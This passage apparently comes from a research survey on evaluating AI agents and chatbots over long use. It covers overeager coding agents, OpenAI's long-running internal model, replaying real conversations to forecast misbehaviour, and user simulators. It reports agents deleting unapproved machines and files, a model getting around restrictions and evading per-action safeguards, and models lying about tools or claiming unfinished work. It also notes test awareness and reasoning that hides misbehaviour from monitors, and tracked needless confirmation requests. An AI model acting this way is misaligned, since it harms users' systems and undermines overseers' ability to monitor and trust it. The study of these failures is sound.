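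Until then, an evaluator can't safely predict how an agent will perform on a two-day project from how it performs on half-hour tasks, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can complete its task correctly and still cause harm by doing things nobody requested. For example, it might fix a bug perfectly but also delete some old files. Each extra action can look minor or even helpful, but many of them can add up over a long run.

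Tang and colleagues found that in 10.2% of the episodes where developers objected to a coding agent, the agent had done more than it was asked to do. This happened about eight times per hundred sessions. In two thirds of these episodes, the agent had widened the scope of the task, sometimes by changing code when the developer had only asked a question about it, and sometimes by adding new infrastructure to a small job. Developers took over the work themselves in 13.3% of the episodes where the agent exceeded the request, a higher share than for any other kind of problem.

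A test can understate how often agents take unrequested actions if its prompt spells out what they are allowed to do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests and checked whether they did anything the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting unrelated files or changing settings. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement.

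The published statistics imply that this difference comes from only about a dozen of roughly 75 scenarios, so the exact rate is uncertain. But removing the statement also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every underlying model that the researchers compared across agents. A prompt that lists permissions tests whether an agent can follow the list. Real users seldom write such a list, so the agent has to work out the limits from the request.

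*SNARE* (2026) extends this work to 24 types of situation and 10,000 runs, with four coding agents and five models. In one example, the user asked only to move an old database to a new format. All four agents opened a file containing login details, though they could have used the details without reading them. The move could still succeed, so a test that checked only the finished database would record no problem.

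It is difficult to judge whether an agent has done too much, because the answer depends on the request. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) give an agent more freedom when the request is "fix the build" than when it is "fix this test". An agent gets a more lenient grade if it asks before doing extra work or only proposes it. Telling the user afterwards and explaining how to undo the change also helps, but only if the change can be undone. The rules treat many small, unrelated additions as more serious than a single one, so a grader has to read the whole trajectory.

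This evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that short tests favour eagerness. A test of the final result usually neither rewards nor penalises unrequested work. If two agents both fix a bug, they get the same score, even if one also rewrote a settings file.

Sometimes the test does catch the extra work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which AI reviewers question a coding agent's plan before it writes the code. One task was to add a single option to a program that writes tables. The agent solved it without the reviewers in a 24-line change. When the reviewers were included, one asked what would happen if a user called a different function, and the agent tried to handle that too. Its 32-line change removed a setting that other code relied on, and it failed the tests. This is only one example, but it shows that review can also introduce new mistakes, which the repair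 rate $r$ doesn't measure.

### Code that passes its tests

The people who maintain code need it to be clear and follow the project's conventions, as well as pass its tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of the software benchmark SWE-bench, for reasons including poor code quality and broken conventions. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

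That finding doesn't depend on long use, since a maintainer can reject a change on the day it arrives. Problems build up over time through the changes that people accept. If an agent solves one problem with a clumsy workaround, it may have to build later features on top of it. A test that starts every agent on a fresh copy of someone else's code doesn't measure this effect.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a way to measure this accumulation. An agent does the same development task under three conditions. In the first, the user gives all the requirements at the start. In the second, the user adds requirements as the work proceeds and leaves all debugging to the agent. In the third, the user adds requirements and also reports problems.

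An ordinary coding benchmark resembles only the version with complete instructions. Comparing that version with the gradual one would show how much worse an agent does when it has to extend its own earlier code without breaking it. The version with bug reports would show how much of that drop an attentive user can prevent. An agent could also score low in the gradual version because it lost track of the request, as in Tack and colleagues' conversations, so a researcher would have to inspect the code as well as the score.

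### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how its tests had missed problems that appeared only when a model worked for a long time. The model was an internal one, built to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI monitored it while a limited number of staff used it.

According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and in some cases it got around restrictions to do things that nobody had approved. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for models that worked over shorter periods, had not revealed this. Safeguards that approved or blocked one action at a time could not catch it either, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could still lead to an unacceptable result.

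OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that improving a model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use. Any evaluation needs this link between test results and real behaviour, but few developers report one. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strong the link was.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained the model specifically to remember them, the model followed its instructions for longer. OpenAI doesn't explain what caused the forgetting, but the survey mentioned earlier describes one possible cause. When software summarises a long run and keeps only what seems relevant to the task, it may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. A short test would end before this happens.

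OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is ignoring a limit, it can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. To test the safeguards, the company recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

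It then restored limited access. Several weeks into the redeployment, it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

This check was limited because the model didn't always repeat what it had done originally, and OpenAI couldn't recreate every situation exactly. The company had also designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so their success here is weaker evidence that they would work on new kinds of problems. OpenAI accepts this, and argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, so a developer also needs a limited release, close monitoring and the ability to stop.

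### Rapid progress on long tasks

AI agents can still do some long projects well. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

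A gain of that size in 13 months suggests that small errors don't always ruin long projects. The arithmetic is consistent with such a gain if agents have become somewhat more accurate at each step, or better at repairing their mistakes. But the index is based on the finished project, so it can't show whether the work held up afterwards or what else the agent did along the way.

Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for the year in mid-January and by early March thought they were much too conservative.

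The uncertainty has grown as the horizons have lengthened. METR's 95% confidence interval for the newer model was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the best models now solve most of its tasks. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Long tests, like short ones, can therefore go out of date, and they cost more to replace.

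OpenAI has seen similar progress among its own researchers. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that when agents were given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

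High benchmark scores still don't guarantee satisfactory work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models some of its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer's standard for its own work is demanding and can reflect preferences that no outsider would know.

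Persistence caused trouble in OpenAI's case, but it is also part of why agents have improved. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of transcripts and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while an early version of GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that didn't work. The agents in UserSWE also solved many more tasks when they had several turns, though a simulated developer helped them.

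## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

Long tests take a lot of work to build and soon go out of date. To make a test resemble real use with less work, OpenAI takes prefixes of real conversations with an older model and has the new model continue them. A prefix may be long, but the new model adds only one reply to it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method *Deployment Simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

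### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
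4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions that a grading model will follow, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Sampling messages rather than whole conversations gives long conversations more weight.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details first. The grader looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

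The researchers express the error of a forecast as a ratio. If $\hat r$ is the forecast rate and $r$ the actual one, the error is

$$E = \max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\ \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 39.0. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, here 39.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 1.6. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of either twice or half the actual rate has an error of 2.

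### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested new models on difficult prompts, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Nine kinds of disallowed content appear both in those tests and in the replays, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

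Part of that lead comes from the extremism category, where none of the four models failed any of the difficult prompts. Those prompts therefore couldn't predict a change in either direction, which accounts for three of their six misses. On the other ten comparisons, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay was right 8 times out of 14 and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing.

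Replay also estimates how often a model will misbehave, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others. Even last year's rates would correlate well with this year's.

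A better comparison is therefore with a forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues had chosen an overall score in advance, based on how surprising the actual counts would be if a forecast were right. On that score, replay did no better than the no-change forecast (p = 0.66).

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

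| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
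| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a success, since neither the old rate nor the difficult prompts could have produced it. But the bad forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed it in the overall score. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast, an error large enough to mislead anyone deciding whether to release the model.

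Replay did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predicting the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in 8 of them. This comparison favours replay, because the old rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category selected. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

Only some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made before its release. The researchers registered the first set on March 6, and it didn't clearly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in both methods they were comparing with replay. In the corrected results, replay beat the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers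 say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their audit on a replay for that model. It was fairly common and the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would catch something subtler.

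OpenAI has since made replay part of its release process, but it hasn't always been able to complete the fifth step. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, for instance in how its tools work, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes of error by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with people, once they had them.

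Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for its actual rate after release. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right compares two sets of prefixes in the same simulation, so it measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second compares simulation and reality on the same kind of prefixes, so it measures the effect of the artificial environment. These effects can partly cancel. If the old prefixes doubled the rate and the environment cut it to a third, the forecast would be two thirds of the actual rate. It would be off by a factor of only 1.5, although the separate errors are factors of 2 and 3.

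The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour.

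In the earlier notation, $C$ is a model's average grade when somebody else wrote the history, and $F$ is its average grade in conversations it helped to produce. The factor for changed prefixes measures much the same difference, using rates of misbehaviour instead of grades. It stayed below about 2.5 in every category, so whether the candidate or its predecessor had written the earlier replies made only a moderate difference for these models. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a candidate that behaved very differently from its predecessor would lead users into different conversations.

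The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period, and they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

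### Whether the model can tell it is a replay

OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced some alignment test results. A prefix from a real conversation should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would. To check this, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, replays and six groups of traditional tests, then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the transcripts.

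| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model's reasoning refers to how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The readers relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When they mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

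The first row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted. The readers classified every transcript from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench as a test, but the model's reasoning in those runs never mentioned being tested for alignment. The other two rows count only suspicions that the model writes out.

Models mentioned tests less often in replays than in real use. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the lower rate came from replays that didn't simulate tools. A model may suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since it last looked, and replays without tools lack these surprises. If that is right, the replays scored well partly because they were less realistic.

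### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next turn may involve hundreds of actions, and the files and services it needs may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent ran a command, this *tool simulator* wrote what the command would have returned. The researchers gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. Where possible, the simulator ran the agent's command on the copied code and returned the real result.

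The researchers worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with the basic tool simulator and 49.5% of the time with the version that had all the extra information.

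That figure comes from a simulator the researchers had improved over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, which they were also strengthening. The rate was lower in later releases, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The record of the original session also helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

Some evidence suggests that the forecasts for agents are right. In replays of employees' sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do serious things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working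 files.

Replay can therefore detect agents that do more than the user asked. A replayed turn from a coding agent is also not very short, because it includes everything the agent does before returning to the user.

The replays showed an improvement in the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

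But GPT-6 Astra also seemed more aware that it might be in a test. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

That check helps only if the model's suspicions appear in its reasoning. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so flags could have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect. Replay may also be less realistic for newer agents than it was for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat.

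### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations for each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for prefixes from recent ChatGPT use. Replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

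That is a decent result for conversations that were two or three years old, most of them very short. Replaying them could even elicit failures that didn't exist when people wrote them. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 resorted to calculator hacking about as often in WildChat replays as in real use. But individual forecasts could be far off, and covering 95% of them would require allowing for an error of about 11 in either direction.

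The forecasts failed where WildChat has little relevant data. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Removing the grader's access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually don't have, had a much smaller effect, raising the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

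Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these had published scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that holds invented multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

This is evidence against the claim that short tests rank models wrongly, at least for safety. A model's behaviour in brief, ordinary chats may predict its behaviour under sustained pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also consider that common faults such as made-up facts may dominate both scores, in which case neither is a good guide to rare and serious failures. Newer models may also do better on both, which would make agreement more likely. An OpenAI model judged the replies and may have favoured its own company's models, though a second OpenAI model produced nearly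 the same ranking.

### A realistic context or more turns

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of each conversation instead of one, and the forecasts didn't meaningfully improve. They published no figures for this, but the result narrows the case against short tests. If one reply in a realistic context forecasts misbehaviour about as well as several, then single-turn benchmarks mislead partly because their prompts are tidy and self-contained, a problem that adding turns won't fix.

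A replayed reply can reflect long use because the prefix already contains the earlier turns of the conversation. If a user has argued with a chatbot for 20 turns, the candidate model has to respond to all 20 turns of pressure. Similarly, replaying the last turn of one of Laban and colleagues' conversations would show a new model the old model's wrong attempts, which seem to cause much of the trouble in those conversations.

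Extra turns might also not have helped because the user's next messages have to be simulated, and a simulated user who is too patient or too passive adds errors of its own. Another possible reason is that the researchers were forecasting the rate of bad replies, which a method that looks at single replies is well suited to. Extra turns might have helped more if they had been forecasting how often a whole conversation ends badly.

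OpenAI still tests models in long conversations with a difficult simulated user. In the mental health tests, 18.0% of GPT-5.5's replies broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Replaying real conversations also forecast an improvement, but a much smaller one of roughly 40%. The forecast may have been smaller because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, while the replayed ones are ordinary.

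Replay is also relevant to the claim that short tests favour eager models. Two of the tracked behaviours, hiding uncertainty and claiming to have finished work that isn't done, are forms of eagerness. The forecasts of their rates in GPT-5.4 were off by factors of only 1.4 and 1.1. So a single reply can reveal eagerness when a grader checks for it, even though people who vote on single replies may reward it. This evidence is weak, because neither rate had changed much since GPT-5.2 and assuming no change would have been even more accurate. Sycophancy wasn't one of the 20 tracked behaviours. A replay might well have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only if the audit had found it or OpenAI had written a grader for it.

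### Failures that replay misses

The user's messages in a prefix were all responses to an older model. If the new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, and if it is more capable, they may check its work less. The comparison after release includes such changes, but for GPT-5.4 it covered only the second and third weeks, so neither the forecast nor the comparison would include habits that take months to form.

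Replay also misses harm that arises only over many replies, such as the effect of a chatbot that keeps giving a user only one side of the evidence. Encouraging emotional reliance is one of the tracked behaviours most likely to build up gradually, and GPT-5.4 did it three times as often as forecast. The published results don't establish whether gradual build-up is why the forecast was too low.

Even an accurate rate per reply doesn't show how many conversations are affected. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 0.2% of its replies. If these lies were independent, a user with a 50-turn conversation would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. If they cluster in certain conversations, fewer users would be affected, but those users would see several. Replay also measures delayed outcomes no better than a short test does, because it grades each reply immediately.

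Rare but serious failures need a different method. OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a replay of a million replies has about a 10% chance of containing a case. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, so the same failure would happen about 250 times a day. Researchers could replay more of the riskier conversations and then correct for over-sampling them, but this works only if they can guess which ones are risky.

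New uses are also harder to forecast, because there are no conversations from them to replay yet. The poor forecasts made from WildChat for agents show how large the resulting errors can be. OpenAI's long-running internal model would probably have been hard to forecast for the same reason, and the company built tests for it from the incidents.

The main study also leaves out a lot of existing use. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, companies on enterprise plans, the coding agent Codex, and every product other developers have built on OpenAI's models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. For coding agents, the published replays come from OpenAI's employees, and the company warns that the results are not a direct measure of safety for anyone else.

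## Designing tests that run as long as real use

Replaying a conversation shows how a new model would reply next, but not how the user would respond. To find out, an evaluator has to continue the conversation with someone playing the user.

### Who plays the user

People are slow and expensive, so most long tests replace them with a user simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing 451 people with 31 simulators. Both groups played the customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, where an agent changes flights or handles returns. The agent was GPT-5.2 for both groups.

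The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with some of them. These models were polite, gave most of the details at the start and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people, probably because those models couldn't follow the task instructions. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

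The error also depends on the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance probably explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because tasks chosen for five failures will tend to go better on another try.

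Replacing one simulator with another raised the agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulators were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, with success rates off by an average of 20.3 and 11.7 points, respectively.

Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of failed conversations with human users to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping confused customers.

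Tests of sycophancy depend on how simulated users react to disagreement. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had simulators write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

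The simulator reacted mostly to whether the chatbot was right. It disputed 21% of the chatbot's challenges that a judging model considered correct and 49% of those it considered incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

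A sycophancy test has to pressure a model when it is right, but this simulator applied most of its pressure when the model was wrong. Two Claude simulators responded to disagreement about as strongly as real users did, but they pushed back far too often overall. Language models assigned the labels behind these results, so the exact rates are uncertain. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem in SPINE by using a simulated user that never conceded.

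Cooperative simulators may also favour agents that act without asking questions. A simulated customer who volunteers everything at the start leaves an agent little reason to ask, so an agent that never asks isn't penalised. Each of the two customer-service studies ran its main comparison with a single agent, so neither can show whether this happens or whether simulators rank agents in the wrong order.

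### Building simulators from real conversations

User simulators make more mistakes as tasks get longer. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested an ordinary simulator on 500 workflows and recorded 152 cases in which it drifted from its goal and 136 in which it stopped too early. A more structured method cut these to 22 and 34. An evaluator who overlooks such errors may blame the agent for them.

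User messages scripted in advance don't work well for testing agents, because a simulated user has to react to what the agent did. *PersonaForge* (2026) analyses real sessions and reports an average of 99.3 tool calls in multi-turn sessions, compared with 9.6 in single-turn sessions. Users pointed out errors in 38.7% of the multi-turn sessions, and more than a third of these corrections came after the agent had used a tool.

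Researchers have begun to build user simulators from logs. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, turned each logged session into written instructions on how that user behaves. They gave these instructions, with examples from similar sessions, to a language model that played the user. They checked whether an agent succeeded as often with the simulator as it had with people. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the user, the method cut the error in the agent's success rate from 21 points to 12. With GPT-5.4 Mini the error stayed at 9 points, and with a small Llama model it rose from 21 to 35.

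A simulator can sound human and still give a poor estimate of how often an agent succeeds with real users. Kantharuban and Mueller tested the method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which generates more realistic personas. On GPT-5.4 Mini, it was the hardest method for a judging model to tell apart from people, but it missed the agent's real success rate by 22 points, compared with 9 for the same model with no persona. People who read conversations from the simulator in *TRACER* (2026) picked out the real user only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, but that result doesn't measure how often an agent would succeed with the simulator.

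Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator on WildChat to convey a whole task while writing like a real user. By their standard, 46.2% of its conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The main training stage used conversations of at most five user turns, so the simulator's performance in long sessions is uncertain.

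For *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also trained customer simulators on people's own reports of what they had been thinking as they chatted. An agent's success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading general models played the customers, compared with 63.6% with people. With every specially trained simulator, the rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. But Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6%, with an older agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

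Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. An evaluator can use the smaller set to correct the simulated result. Let $\bar s$ be the agent's success rate over all the simulated tasks. On the tasks done both ways, let $\bar s_h$ be its rate with the simulator and $\bar h$ its rate with people. The corrected estimate is

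$$\hat p = \bar s + (\bar h - \bar s_h)$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 of these, it succeeds 80% of the time with the simulator and 65% with people. Subtracting that 15-point gap from 78% gives an estimated success rate with people of 63%. This estimate is more precise than one from the 100 human tests alone only if the simulated and human outcomes differ on fewer than about a quarter of those tasks. To compare two agents, people have to test both, because simulated customers who are too easy may raise one agent's score more than the other's.

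Some long tests would be unsafe to run with real people. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from 516 psychotherapy cases. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated them more authentic, on average, than earlier ones. Long conversations with these patients revealed safety failures in AI models.

Simulating whole months of someone's life is harder to justify. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of people's work and home lives for *E2Sim*. Because the language model kept choosing actions that turned out well, long projects finished unrealistically fast, and the researchers had to select among possible outcomes at random. Their scores measure whether the simulated life is coherent, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't show that it resembles a real one.

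### When to judge

An evaluator can rate each reply, rate the conversation as a whole, or wait for the result. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two approaches on chatbots of the time, in conversations with six messages from each side.

No method of evaluating the models was best in every case. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Comparing two whole conversations worked best when the models differed in ways that emerged only over several turns, such as in average reply length. Rating one model at a time worked well for similar models of different sizes.

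Each method also has a weakness in long tests. When people choose between two replies, the conversation continues from the one they chose, so a mistake they notice and reject can't affect later turns. People who judge a whole conversation tend to give extra weight to its beginning and end.

SEAL Showdown is an arena inside a chat application, where users vote on models' replies. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally interrupts a chat to show a reply from the user's current model beside one from a rival, then continues with the reply the user prefers. Because the votes come from the middle of ordinary conversations, their context is closer to that of real use. But users still judge a single reply as soon as they see it, so the test still differs from long use in feedback and timing.

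Showdown's voters had tastes similar to those of voters on other arenas. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Voters also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

Averaging marks over turns can hide an early mistake that ruins everything after it. Suppose a charity needs a grant budget of no more than £20,000 including tax. Model A assumes in its second reply that the limit excludes tax, then builds eight excellent replies on that assumption. Model B writes plainer replies but gets the limit right.

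| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turns 3 to 10 | Average mark | Budget within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 9 each | 8.3 | No |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 each | 7.0 | Yes |

A has the higher average mark, but the funder rejects its budget. A longer conversation would make the average more misleading, since A's average would be almost 8.9 after 50 turns. The evaluator should score the finished budget and use the marks for each turn to find where it went wrong.

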